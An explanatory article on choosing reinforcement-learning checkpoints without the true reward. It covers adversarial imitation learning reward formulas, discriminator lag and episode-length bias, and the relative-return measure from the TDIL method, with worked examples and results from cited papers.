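# Choosing a reinforcement-learning checkpoint without the true reward: relative return and its limits

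## The problem: many saved policies and no true score

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and observes the next state. For example, a simulated one-legged robot observes the angles and speeds of its joints, sets the force on each motor, and receives a small reward for every moment it stays upright and moves forward. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward.

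The rule that maps states to actions is the agent's policy. In current systems the policy is a neural network, and the network's parameters fix its behaviour. An episode is one run of the task, from a starting state until time runs out or the robot falls over. The sum of the rewards over an episode is its return:

return = r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T

Starting positions vary and policies are often partly random, so a single episode is weak evidence of a policy's quality. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, averaged 50 episodes for each measurement. Many algorithms maximise a discounted sum of rewards during training, in which later rewards count for less, but researchers usually judge the resulting policy by the undiscounted sum. The true return is the undiscounted sum of the reward the designer cares about.

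A checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved at one moment of training. Each copy takes little storage. *Ctrl-Z* (2019), which proposes reverting to an earlier policy when performance falls, gives the size of most networks' parameters as a few megabytes. A training run therefore produces many candidates, and somebody has to pick one to use. The obvious choice is the last, since it has had the most training.

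### Why the last checkpoint is an unsafe default

More training does not reliably produce a better policy. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) gives a mild example. It compares the starting policy with checkpoints saved after 25, 50, 75, 100 and 125 training steps. On the development set, the checkpoint from step 100 beat the final one on every quality score used for the choice. This difference was visible because those scores were available.

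The swings can be far larger. In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) took policies trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They updated copies of the same policy on many different small batches of training data and measured the return of each resulting policy. Those returns had a standard deviation of about 799 points on Walker2D, a simulated two-legged walker, and about 106 on Ant, a four-legged robot. (Reward scales differ between tasks, so the two numbers are not directly comparable.) The resulting policies share the same training up to the last batch, so whether the checkpoint saved at the end of a run is good can be partly luck.

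The last checkpoint may not be the best, partly because the algorithm optimises an estimate of the true return. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) examined methods that repeatedly adjust the parameters in the direction estimated to raise the return, and found that the objective these methods optimise often fails to reflect the true reward. The estimated directions also correlated poorly with the true ones, and the correlation weakened as training went on.

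Errors in predicted value also harm the policy. Many algorithms train a second network to predict the return that will follow an action, and the policy then moves towards actions with high predictions. These predictions can be very wrong for actions the agent has rarely tried. In *For SALE*, Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues (2023) show ten training runs on Ant in which performance trends upwards but has large dips that coincide with jumps in the predicted value. They stabilise the predictions and also recommend checkpoints, which means holding each policy fixed for several episodes, recording how well it does, and using the best one so far at test time. This is sensible, but it requires a reward to identify the best policy.

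### Imitation learning and the learned reward

In imitation learning, the agent doesn't receive that reward and learns instead from demonstrations, which are recorded trajectories of an expert doing the task. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the setting as one where the learner doesn't know the reward function. Imitation learning is usually used because, for many tasks, such as driving, a person can show good behaviour far more easily than write down a formula for it. Demonstrations may still be scarce. *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning* (Chiang, Lan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a surgical procedure so rare that only one recorded operation exists.

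*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* points out that knowing a task's causal structure is not enough to determine a policy's expected reward if the reward function is unknown. Every method of choosing a checkpoint without the true return therefore relies on an assumption, normally that the expert does well under the hidden reward. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) assumes that the expert's total reward is high, but possibly not the highest attainable.

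The simplest kind of imitation is behavioural cloning, ordinary supervised learning in which a network learns to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. It provides a training loss, but this is a poor guide to reward. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) found extremely large fluctuations in the reward cloned policies earned from one update to the next, while the loss surface stayed smooth and good and bad policies lay very close together. In *RACE* (2026), Kim, Nah and Lee trained 80 cloned policies on simulated two-armed manipulation tasks and saved 12 checkpoints from each run. The checkpoint with the smallest mean squared action error on held-out demonstrations was not the best one in any of the 80 runs. On physical robots, they needed 1,800 trials to find the checkpoints' true ranking, and those trials covered only three tasks for each of two types of policy.

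Cloning has another weakness: small errors compound, because each one carries the agent a little further from the states the expert visited. Adversarial imitation learning addresses this by letting the agent practise, with a learned reward in place of the missing one. The learned reward comes from a discriminator, a classifier trained on expert data and agent data, whose output D is the probability that a given state and action came from the expert. Training repeats four steps:

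1. **Act.** The agent runs its current policy in the environment and stores what happened.
2. **Update the discriminator.** The classifier trains further on expert data and on the agent's stored data.
3. **Score.** The discriminator's output, passed through a formula, gives each stored step a learned reward.
4. **Update the policy.** A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more of that learned reward.

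Chiang and colleagues use the same cycle but train their classifier to predict whether one state can be reached from another in a single step.

An agent's raw return, its total learned reward over an episode, depends on the formula chosen in the third step as well as on how well the agent imitates. Orsini and colleagues compare several formulas. One common choice is −ln(1 − D), which gives 2.3 for a step that the discriminator rates 90% likely to be the expert's (D = 0.9), 0.69 at 50% and 0.11 at 10%. Every value is positive, so an agent can raise its total by making the episode last longer. An agent that survives 1,000 steps at D = 0.5 collects about 693 points, while one that looks much more like the expert (D = 0.9) but falls after 200 steps collects about 461. Favoring the longer episode may happen to be right in a walking task, but it would be wrong in a task where the goal is to finish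 quickly. The alternative ln D − ln(1 − D) is zero at D = 0.5 and negative below it, so it does not reward survival alone.

The true return can also fall for reasons specific to adversarial training. When Orsini and colleagues started from a cloned policy, which is much better than a random one, its quality usually deteriorated quickly at first because the policy was learning from the noise of an untrained discriminator and value network. Adversarial training also has no obvious stopping point. Boborzi, Straehle and colleagues (2022) make this a central complaint in *Imitation Learning by State-Only Distribution Matching*. They argue that it is often unstable and lacks a reliable sign of convergence, so without the true reward one may deploy a bad policy.

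Choosing between checkpoints depends heavily on whether the learned reward is fixed or still changing. In the four-step cycle it keeps changing, because the discriminator trains alongside the policy. The discriminator might give the same trajectory 900 points after one million steps of training and 600 after two million, as its scale changes. If a checkpoint from the first million steps has a raw return of 800 and one from the second million has 700, different versions of the discriminator scored them, so the raw returns are not enough to tell which is better. Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, warn that comparing such totals across timesteps can mislead for this reason.

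A frozen learned reward no longer changes while the policy trains, so it scores all checkpoints on the same scale. Boborzi and colleagues list several methods of this kind. One estimates which states and actions fall within the expert's range and rewards the agent for staying there. Another trains a group of cloned policies and bases the reward on the variance among them. According to Chiang and colleagues, these methods need a lot of expert data because the reward has to be good before policy training starts. A frozen reward can also be wrong, in which case it is wrong in the same way for every checkpoint.

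When the reward changes during training, one can score every saved policy afterwards with the final discriminator, which serves as a fixed reward. This puts the checkpoints on a common scale, but it requires rerunning the old policies or keeping their trajectories. It also doesn't show that the final discriminator is accurate.

### Blind selection, oracle selection and the gap between them

Blind selection means choosing a checkpoint without the true return. Oracle selection means choosing the one with the highest measured true return, which in practice is possible only in a test environment where the experimenters can look up the hidden reward. Oracle selection serves as the upper mark, and the distance from it is the selection loss:

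selection loss = (oracle − blind) / oracle

If the oracle checkpoint has a return of 4,000 and the one chosen without the true reward has a return of 3,800, the loss is 200/4,000, or 5%. Chiang and colleagues report the same quantity as a performance decrease, with the sign reversed.

The measure depends on where the reward's zero is set. If every step of a 1,000-step episode earned one more point, the two returns would become 5,000 and 4,800, and the loss would drop to 4% although the choice is no better. Kim and colleagues avoid this by dividing the gap by the difference between the best and the worst checkpoint. If the worst one in the example earns 3,000, the loss is 200/1,000, or 20%. But that figure depends on the worst checkpoint in the pool, and including a nearly untrained policy makes the loss from almost any choice look small. The oracle mark is also measured, and taking the highest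 of many noisy averages favours a checkpoint that was lucky in its test episodes, which sets the mark somewhat too high.

For years few researchers measured this gap because of how the field runs its experiments. The standard benchmarks use simulated robots and come with a reward function. Researchers hide the reward from the agent during training and use it at the end to grade the result, which is legitimate because the result has to be graded somehow. It becomes a problem when they also use the reward to choose which checkpoint or training settings to grade. Hussenot and colleagues call this standard practice and a major flaw. They argue that if the reward were available for choosing the agent, one could train on it directly and would not need imitation.

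Selecting policies by their true return makes the algorithms look better than they are. In experiments by Hussenot and colleagues, some policies selected this way performed significantly better than the expert, including cloned policies, which only copy the expert. The researchers attribute this to the selection process, and it is hard to think of another good explanation.

Researchers still use the true reward to compare settings and choose models, partly because it is convenient and partly because it is sometimes defensible. The study by Orsini and colleagues, which appeared in the same year as that of Hussenot and colleagues and shares most of its authors, ranked the settings of more than 500,000 trained agents by the environment's own reward. Its purpose was to learn which design choices matter, and it averaged each agent's score over the whole of training rather than picking out the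 best checkpoint. Still, someone without access to the reward could not have found the winning settings that way. Chiang and colleagues object to earlier work that used the true reward to stop training early or pick the best model, but their own headline comparison uses oracle selection, which relies on the true reward, for every method. They test blind selection, which does not use it, separately in the appendix. Using oracle selection for every method is fair to the competing algorithms, but a user without the reward should not expect to get the headline scores.

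There are four main views on what such a user should trust. The first is that a learned reward good enough for training is also good enough for selecting a checkpoint, so the raw return is sufficient. Chiang and colleagues would instead use the relative return, which divides the raw return by the expert's total under the same learned reward at the same point in training. Hussenot and colleagues favour measuring how far the agent's behaviour is from the demonstrations, without the learned reward. The most sceptical view is that no substitute removes the need for some true evaluation. These views differ mainly on whether errors in the learned reward cancel in the ratio, whether a substitute that follows the true return also picks a good checkpoint, and whether it remains reliable when optimised.

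## The view that the raw learned return is enough

The simplest form of blind selection is to keep the checkpoint with the highest raw return. Training already optimizes this return, and measuring it requires no extra computation because the training program already adds up the learned reward for each episode.

The case is strongest when the reward is frozen. Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, add random noise to recorded expert movements and train a network to undo it. The network learns to score how close any movement comes to the recorded ones, and this score becomes the reward, which is frozen before policy training starts. The method has 50 versions of the score, from coarse to fine, and can switch between them as the policy changes. Each version divides the network's output by a different noise level, so a user can compare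 checkpoints by raw return only if the same version scored them.

A reward with a stable scale can still be inaccurate. Diwan and colleagues compared their method, which uses a frozen reward, with adversarial motion priors (AMP), whose reward changes during training. With 74 recorded clips of walking and 26 of running, the two methods copied the expert's poses about equally well. On two tasks with a single clip each, AMP had a lower average error, at 0.41 metres against 0.66 for a shuffling "mummy walk" and 0.58 against 0.78 for a spinning kick. The runs varied a lot, but these results are consistent with the concern that a frozen reward needs plenty of expert data. Long training against a frozen reward can also raise the raw return while the true return falls.

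A learned reward that changes during training can sometimes follow the true return too. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arnob, 2020) used 50 expert trajectories to train an agent on Custom Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that has to run forward. The aim was to choose among four ways of computing the policy's reward, which came either from the discriminator's output or directly from a reward network inside the discriminator, with that network seeing either the state alone or the state and the action. The best version took its reward directly from the state-only network, and Arnob reports that its total learned reward "replicates the actual performance curve".

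This was one training run with one random seed. Arnob didn't try other seeds or environments because the four versions differed so much, which is a fair reason for settling on a reward formula but is little evidence about choosing checkpoints. The comparison was also made by eye, between two curves that both climb as the agent learns to run, and many quantities that grow during training would look similar. Choosing a checkpoint usually depends on the smaller ups and downs late in training, and one run can't establish that these match in the two curves.

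Arnob's design may also have helped, because its reward network can still give some states more reward than others once the agent matches the expert. Its discriminator compares the reward network's output with the policy's probability of taking the action, so the discriminator's output, D, can settle at 0.5 while rewards still differ. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the original adversarial method, the reward is computed directly from D, so it becomes constant at that point.

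### The log 2 ceiling

GAIL's usual reward is −log(1 − D), with log the natural logarithm. Let e be the share of the expert's steps that fall on a particular state and action, and a the agent's share. If the discriminator trains on equal amounts of expert and agent data and has learned all it can, then

D = e / (e + a)

and the reward is

−log(1 − D) = log(1 + e/a)

Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, give an equivalent expression in terms of log(e/a). The next step is to average it over everything the agent does. The logarithm curves downwards, so by Jensen's inequality the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average:

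average of log(1 + e/a) ≤ log(1 + average of e/a)

The agent visits each state and action with share a, so the average of e/a is the sum of a × (e/a), which is the sum of e over everything the agent visits. The expert's shares add up to 1, so this sum is at most 1. The agent's mean reward per step is therefore at most log(1 + 1) = log 2, or about 0.693. It reaches log 2 only when the agent's shares match the expert's exactly, because e/a must be the same everywhere the agent goes and the agent must cover everything the expert does.

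This supports the raw-return view. The shortfall below log 2 is a standard measure of difference, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's behaviour and an equal mixture of the agent's and the expert's. If somebody fully retrained the discriminator for each checkpoint, the mean reward per step would rank the checkpoints by closeness to the expert, even though the reward function changes between them. But the differences near the top would be tiny. If the expert divides its time equally between two behaviours, an agent that divides its time 60/40 averages 0.688, while a perfect copy averages 0.693. Ordinary noise between episodes could easily hide that gap.

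The ceiling depends on the assumptions. With ten expert examples for every agent example, it becomes log 11, or about 2.4. The derivation also assumes a discriminator with unlimited data and no limits on what it can represent, whereas real discriminators learn from a few demonstrations, often with penalties that keep their output smooth. The ceiling applies to the mean reward per step, while the raw return is a total. For the alternative reward log D − log(1 − D), the ceiling is zero, because the average of log(e/a) is at most log 1.

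### When the discriminator lags

In practice, the policy and the discriminator take turns, and the discriminator is often behind. Return to the expert that divides its time equally between two behaviours, A and B, and suppose the agent spends 90% of its time on A. A fully trained discriminator gives each step of A a reward of 0.44 and each step of B a reward of 1.79, because B looks much more typical of the expert. If the agent shifts towards B before the discriminator trains again, its mean reward goes through the ceiling:

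| Agent's time on A / B | Policy the discriminator last trained on | Raw return over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90 / 10 | 90 / 10 | 577 |
| 40 / 60 | 90 / 10 | 1,252 |
| 50 / 50 (exact match) | 50 / 50 | 693 |
| 0 / 100 | 90 / 10 | 1,792 |

Among the first three policies, the 40/60 agent has the highest raw return. The next agent copies the expert perfectly, but the raw return falls from 1,252 to 693. The agent in the last row, which only ever does B, is further from the expert than the original agent was, yet it has the highest raw return of all. A high raw return can therefore mean either a better policy or an outdated discriminator. Chiang and colleagues, using a different learned reward, saw raw return rise and then fall in three simulated walking and hopping tasks without a matching fall in true return.

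One source of lag is too little discriminator training. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies adversarial training to written reasoning. According to the paper, one discriminator update per policy step leaves the discriminator under-trained, which makes the reward noisy and open to exploitation.

The training data is another source. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, reduced the amount of practice the agent needs by training the discriminator on a stored mixture of all the agent's past policies. Reweighting the old data could correct for the mismatch with the current policy, but they found the algorithm worked well without it. Without reweighting, the log 2 ceiling no longer applies to the current policy, even if the discriminator has learned all it can from the mixture, because the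 current policy may favour behaviour that is rare in the older data.

The same algorithm recalculates the reward with the latest discriminator whenever it reuses an old step. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) explains that it does this because the reward drifts as the policy changes, which makes older rewards outdated. Anyone who picks the highest raw return from a training log therefore compares returns computed from rewards the algorithm no longer uses.

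Diwan and colleagues tested this instability more directly. They trained an AMP agent on a walking task for 2, 5 or 10 million samples, then stopped updating the policy and continued training the discriminator. The rewards for the unchanged policy varied widely. Some of that spread may reflect ordinary variation across the separate episodes they used, but an unchanged policy should get a stable score. They argue that a discriminator learns to separate the expert's data from the agent's current data and can give almost arbitrary outputs elsewhere. When the policy reaches new states, its rewards may therefore mean very little.

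A mean reward close to log 2 isn't evidence that the agent matches the expert. An untrained discriminator that outputs 0.5 for everything also gives log 2 at every step. Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with exactly this constant reward and no demonstrations. Its mean reward was the same as a perfect imitator's, but its true return was around 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's.

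A trained discriminator can produce a similar reading. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) trained a GAIL agent to play Klask, a tabletop game in which players use magnets to move pegs and hit a ball into a goal. The discriminator's loss was about 0.68, close to the log 2 expected from guessing, and its accuracy was 55–60%. The agent had nevertheless settled into passively returning to the centre of the board. When they varied only the distance between peg and ball, the discriminator's output stayed between 0.50 and 0.52, which gives a reward of about 0.69 to 0.74 per step under −log(1 − D).

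They caution that this narrow range may not have caused the poor play. They had also paused discriminator training whenever its accuracy on the agent's data exceeded 75%. The agent's movement commands were up to five times as fast as the expert's limit, so a fully trained discriminator could probably have told the two apart by speed alone. A weak discriminator therefore explains the near-log-2 loss better than a good imitation does.

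### Long and short episodes

Even a perfect discriminator doesn't remove the bias of −log(1 − D) towards long episodes. Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate this with a task that has a start, a middle and a goal. The expert goes through them in order, while the agent returns once from the middle to the start before going on to the goal.

For the looping agent, a fully trained discriminator gives 0.69 for each move from start to middle, 0 for going back, and 1.10 for reaching the goal. The total is 2.48, or 0.62 per step, which is below the ceiling. An agent that copied the expert exactly would get log 2 for each of its two steps from a fully trained discriminator, for a total of 1.39. The looping agent therefore has the higher raw return, even though the discriminator isn't lagging behind the agent in either case.

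This bias can also make training fail. Kostrikov and colleagues gave an agent 600 human demonstrations of two tasks in which finishing quickly matters: moving a robot arm to a block and pushing one block next to another. With −log(1 − D) as the reward and no correction for episode endings, the agent completely failed to recover the expert's behaviour.

The formula log D has the opposite bias. It is never positive, so each extra step can only lower the total, and an agent may gain by ending the episode early. The mixed formula log D − log(1 − D) is mostly negative early in training, because the discriminator easily identifies an untrained agent. Chirra and colleagues suspect that this explains the mixed formula's poor results on MinAtar, a set of small arcade games where agents can avoid further negative rewards by losing quickly.

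To correct this, Kostrikov and colleagues add an "absorbing state", an artificial state that the agent enters when an episode ends and never leaves. The discriminator learns a reward for this state too, so the time after an early ending no longer automatically earns zero reward. Orsini and colleagues found that −log(1 − D) did much better than the other formulas on tasks with variable episode lengths, but that this advantage disappeared once they added absorbing states, because much of its apparent success had come from rewarding survival. For checkpoint selection, the recorded total would also have to include the absorbing state's reward up to a common time limit, since a sum that stops when the robot falls over omits the correction.

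Dividing the return by the number of steps removes the direct effect of episode length, but then an agent that behaves like the expert for 50 steps and falls over can look as good as one that behaves like the expert for 1,000. A more basic problem is that GAIL does not guarantee that the expert's trajectories are optimal under the discriminator's reward, as *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) points out. They are not optimal in the three-state task, for example.

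### Newer reward designs

Recent work has made adversarial training steadier, mostly by limiting extreme rewards and keeping the discriminator up to date. The reward formula −log(1 − D) gives 4.6 at D = 0.99 and 9.2 at D = 0.9999, so a few overconfident discriminator scores can inflate the return of a whole episode. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, describes a method that caps the reward. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* combines a cap with stored past data and several discriminator updates per policy update. Orsini and colleagues had earlier found only small gains from capping this formula. A cap limits how much occasional outliers distort the raw return, but any cap above log 2 still allows a lagging discriminator to give rewards that are too high.

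Chirra and colleagues looked for a better formula instead. They had a language model write and recombine candidates, tested 200 of them, and arrived at

reward = 0.5 × sigmoid(x) × (tanh(x) + 1), where x = log(e/a)

Sigmoid and tanh are S-shaped functions, and the new reward stays between 0 and 1. On the game used for the search, it brought the agent's trajectories 20% closer to the expert's than GAIL did and raised the agent's normalised return by 12.5%. It also beat GAIL under three of five ways of regularising the discriminator. Chirra and colleagues suggest that it helps by giving almost no reward for near-random behaviour. At x = −2, the new reward is about 0.002, compared with 0.13 for GAIL. This lower reward weakens the incentive to survive by any means, although the reward is still never negative.

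Better training does not make the raw return a better guide, however. With a fully trained discriminator, a perfect copy of the expert has x = 0 and gets 0.25 per step. Suppose another agent copies the expert two-thirds of the time and spends the rest on something the expert never does. While it copies the expert, e/a is 1.5 and the reward is 0.415. The rest of the time it gets zero, so it averages 0.277 per step, more than the perfect copy. GAIL's formula ranks them correctly, giving the partial copy 0.611 and the perfect copy 0.693. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that their formula does not correspond to a valid measure of divergence and has no theoretical guarantee. Steadier training may justify using it, but a worse imitator can have the highest raw return even when the discriminator is perfect and all episodes have the same length.

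## The view that the agent should be scored against the expert

When the learned reward keeps changing, the agent's raw return can rise because the agent improved or because the discriminator changed. Scoring the expert demonstration helps to tell these apart because the demonstration is a fixed recording. If its total under the learned reward falls from 500 to 200, the discriminator must have changed. Chiang and colleagues measure the agent's return against that total.

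Relative return was proposed in 2024 as part of a method called transition discriminator-based imitation learning (TDIL). TDIL's learned reward works differently from GAIL's, which affects what the ratio measures.

### Learning from a single demonstration

TDIL addresses the case where the agent has exactly one demonstration. The agent can practise in the environment, but it has no human feedback and no experience of similar tasks. One example from Chiang and colleagues is keeping a car stable during a tyre blowout, for which there may be very few recordings. The agent may also start somewhere the expert didn't, and then has to reach the expert's path before it can follow it.

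GAIL gives such an agent little reward to learn from. A fully trained GAIL discriminator gives no reward for anything the expert never did. When states are continuous, like the joint angles of a robot, one trajectory covers a tiny fraction of the possible states, and an untrained agent will almost never reach those states. Chiang and colleagues trained GAIL on one demonstration for each of five simulated robots. Its true return was 966 on Ant, against the expert's 6,561, and 554 on Walker2D, against 6,123. They list scarce reward, unstable training and inefficient use of practice as likely causes.

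If the agent is rewarded for being close to the expert, ordinary distance is a poor measure of closeness because it ignores what the environment allows. Chiang and colleagues show this in a small grid world with barriers between some cells. An agent rewarded for a small straight-line distance to the expert got stuck just above the goal, on the wrong side of a barrier. Distance is also the same in both directions, though many movements are easier one way than the other. A car on a motorway can easily reach a point 20 metres ahead but can't safely reach one 20 metres behind.

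### Expert proximity and the transition discriminator

Chiang and colleagues therefore define closeness by what the agent can reach. A state is in "expert proximity" if a single action can take the agent from it to a state in the demonstration. In the grid world, a cell next to the expert's path is in expert proximity unless a barrier blocks the way.

The agent doesn't know the environment's rules, so it has to estimate which moves are possible. A neural network called the transition discriminator takes two states, x and y, and outputs D(x, y), a number between 0 and 1. Ideally, D(x, y) is 1 if some action leads from x to y in one step and 0 if none does.

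The training examples come from the replay buffer, which stores the steps the agent has taken in practice:

- **Positive examples** are pairs of states that followed one another in the buffer. The agent made these moves, so they must be possible.
- **Random negatives** pair two states drawn separately from the buffer. Most such pairs are far apart, so a single step rarely connects them.
- **Reversed negatives** are real moves with the order swapped. A robot that has just tipped over usually can't return to its previous posture in one step.

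Some of the negative labels are wrong. Two random states may happen to be one step apart, and some moves can be undone. To limit the damage, the training loss gives positive examples a weight α and negative ones a weight 1 − α:

loss = −[α × average of log D over positives + (1 − α) × average of log(1 − D) over negatives]

Chiang and colleagues found that α = 0.99 worked well on all five robots, but with 0.5 or 0.67 training took longer on some of them. The reversed negatives made a clear difference only on Humanoid, the most complex robot. Leaving them out reduced its average true return from 5,758 to 4,868 and made the results vary much more between runs.

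In GAIL the demonstration supplies the positive examples, and with only one demonstration the discriminator can simply memorise it. TDIL's discriminator learns from millions of the agent's own moves instead, which Chiang and colleagues say makes overfitting less likely. TDIL needs the demonstration only when it calculates the reward. If the agent's action takes it to state s′, and the expert's states are e₀, e₁, …, e_N, then

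learned reward = D(s′, e₀) + D(s′, e₁) + … + D(s′, e_N)

Suppose the agent arrives in a state from which it could reach e₇ and e₈ in one step, but no other expert state. A perfect discriminator gives that step a reward of 2. On the expert's own path, each state leads at least to the next one, so a 200-step demonstration would get a total reward of about 200 if no other expert states were reachable in one step.

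This reward depends on where the agent ends up, and it doesn't check whether the agent acts as the expert would. TDIL has two ways to add that. One version trains the policy on the proximity reward and also clones the expert's actions. The other mixes the proximity reward with GAIL's, giving GAIL's a weight of 90%. (Chiang and colleagues chose this weight by comparing true returns, though they report expert-level results for any weight from 10% to 90%.)

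Under oracle selection, both versions reached or came very close to the expert's true return on all five robots. With the proximity reward alone, the average fell from 15,666 to 12,630 on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, and from 6,434 to 3,995 on Ant. The formula for relative return still uses only the proximity reward, so it leaves out the part of TDIL that teaches the expert's actions, which the agent clearly needs on some tasks.

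### The ratio

The relative return of a checkpoint is

relative return = (agent's total proximity reward) / (expert's total proximity reward)

The agent's total covers its own episode and the expert's total covers the demonstration. For each checkpoint, the procedure is:

1. Run the policy for an episode and record the states it reaches.
2. Pair each of these states with every expert state, and add up the discriminator's outputs.
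3. Score the demonstration in the same way with the same discriminator, pairing each state with the other expert states.
4. Divide the agent's total by the expert's.

The user then keeps the checkpoint with the highest ratio. If the episode and the demonstration both last about 1,000 steps, each total is the sum of about a million outputs. The network can process the pairs in large batches, and scoring the demonstration requires no extra practice in the environment. The user must calculate the ratio during training or save the discriminator along with each policy, because the ratio can't be recovered from the policies alone.

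TDIL calculates rewards with a second copy of the discriminator, meant to follow the first slowly and smooth out sudden changes. (The published update rule would make the copy catch up almost immediately, so its two weights are probably swapped.) The same copy scores both the agent and the expert, which is what matters for the ratio.

The ratio divides total rewards rather than averages, so it reflects how long the agent lasts. An agent that copies the expert for 100 steps of a 1,000-step task and then falls over gets a ratio of roughly 0.1. The ratio can exceed 1 because an agent that stays where many expert states are within reach can collect more reward than the expert did.

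Relative return can rank checkpoints differently from raw return only if the reward changes during training. If the reward is fixed, the expert's return is the same at every checkpoint, and dividing every score by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking. Relative return therefore can't correct a bad ranking produced by a fixed reward.

*A Change of Frame Makes the Capture Point Proprioceptive* (2026) describes a problem of that kind. In it, a humanoid robot learned to balance on one leg using a reward for following recorded movements. The reward levelled off during training and was essentially uncorrelated with how often each checkpoint succeeded in a simulated test. The best checkpoint was neither the last nor the one with the highest reward. A reward for following a movement normally has a fixed formula, so dividing it by the recorded movement's score wouldn't have helped.

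"Relative return" can also be confused with the "relative reward" that Boborzi and colleagues plot in their comparison of imitation methods. Relative reward is the agent's true return divided by the expert's, so a value of 1 matches the expert's performance. This ratio is a common way to report results across tasks with different scales, but calculating it requires the true reward, so it can't help choose a checkpoint when that reward is hidden.

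### The argument that errors cancel

Chiang and colleagues don't claim that the discriminator is accurate throughout training. They presume that its errors affect the agent's total and the expert's total in a similar way, so that the errors drop out when one divides the two. Suppose that an accurate discriminator would give the agent a total of A and the expert a total of E, and that the current one multiplies every total by c. Then

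relative return = (c × A) / (c × E) = A / E

The factor c may differ between checkpoints, as long as it is the same for the agent and the expert at each checkpoint.

Take two checkpoints from the same run:

| Checkpoint | Agent's raw return | Expert's total | Relative return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 300 | 500 | 0.60 |
| Late | 190 | 200 | 0.95 |

The early checkpoint has the higher raw return, 300 to 190. But the expert's total fell by 60% between the two checkpoints, although the demonstration is the same recording, so the late discriminator evidently scores much more strictly. If it lowered the early agent's score by the same proportion as the expert's, the early agent would receive 0.4 × 300 = 120 points. That is well below the late agent's 190, so the late checkpoint has the higher relative return.

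The conclusion depends on the discriminator's errors being proportional to the agent's and expert's totals. If the early discriminator had overestimated the expert's total but got the agent's about right, the early checkpoint might have been the better one. Chiang and colleagues give the example of a discriminator that consistently over- or underestimates rewards. Its errors could plausibly cancel, but they don't measure the errors in the two totals separately.

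Their explanation of why raw return falls is easier to check against the formula. As the agent improves, it spends more time near the expert's states and collects more data there, so the discriminator becomes more accurate in that region. Higher accuracy can lower the raw return considerably, because each step's reward is a sum over every expert state.

If only one of 1,000 expert states is within reach and the discriminator gives each of the others 0.01, the errors add about 10 points to the single point the agent has earned. If the error shrinks to 0.002 per state, the reward for that step falls from about 11 to about 3, even though the agent has done the same thing. Chiang and colleagues report accuracies between 98.8% and 99.6% on negative pairs, but in a sum this long the remaining errors can still outweigh the correct part. Because these errors add to the total instead of multiplying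 it, it is less obvious that a ratio removes them.

### What the training curves show

The main evidence that relative return follows the true return comes from training curves. Chiang and colleagues trained TDIL on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Ant, Humanoid and Walker2D in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with five random seeds per task and 3 million steps per run. They plotted the agent's true return, raw return and relative return over training.

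The raw return rose and then fell on Hopper, Ant and Walker2D. The relative return followed the true return on all five tasks, which is much better evidence than Arnob's single run on one task.

The raw-return curves are also a useful control, because they show what happens without dividing by the expert's total. The division seems to have corrected a real error in late training, when many of the serious candidates appear.

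Chiang and colleagues call the correlation "significant", "clear" and "strong" but give no correlation coefficient, so it is unclear how close the match is. Someone choosing between relative return and another measure would want the coefficient for each task, preferably calculated over the later part of training, because the initial climb from zero makes any correlation look high.

They also divided each curve by its own maximum. This doesn't change which checkpoint a curve ranks highest, so the trends can still be compared, but it hides the actual values. If the true return climbed to the expert's level while the relative return climbed only to 0.4, both curves would peak at 1 and could look identical. The curves therefore can't confirm the most natural reading of the ratio, that 0.95 means the agent is nearly as good as the expert and 0.4 means it is far behind. A user without the true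 reward would want to know whether that reading is correct, because the best checkpoint from a bad run may not be good enough to use.

Two curves can also rise together but peak at different late checkpoints. In a separate test, however, the checkpoints with the highest relative return had true returns only 2–4% below the oracle's on average.

### Later work

Nobody appears to have adopted relative return or tested it again since 2024, although Chiang and colleagues released their code and expert data. Researchers looking for ways to choose checkpoints may not have come across the measure, because it takes up little space in a paper about a training method. The evidence for it comes from the people who proposed it, using one learned reward on one family of simulated robots.

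The closest thing to outside evidence predates the proposal and concerns the learned reward without division by the expert's total. Boborzi and colleagues trained OPOLO, an adversarial method that learns from the expert's states without seeing its actions. They chose its checkpoints without the true return, either by the lowest policy loss or by the highest learned reward over ten consecutive rounds of training. They trained three policies per setting and tested each for ten episodes. The true returns of the chosen policies varied widely, and Boborzi and colleagues suggest that loss and reward are less informative when a policy and a discriminator train against each other. This supports the complaint about raw return, but they didn't test the division, so the result doesn't show that it would have helped.

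More recent work on choosing checkpoints has used other measures. In their study of robot policies, Kim and colleagues compare their own score with two measures of prediction error on held-out demonstrations and with a measure of how far an action strays from the expert's usual range. They don't include relative return, which would have been awkward to add because their policies train without a discriminator and they aim to rank checkpoints without running them.

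*Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) covers language models trained on a reward. It scores each checkpoint without using an expert, by averaging the reward on the hardest samples (for example, the hardest 3%) from the training steps just before it. This changes which samples count, whereas relative return changes the scale used to score them.

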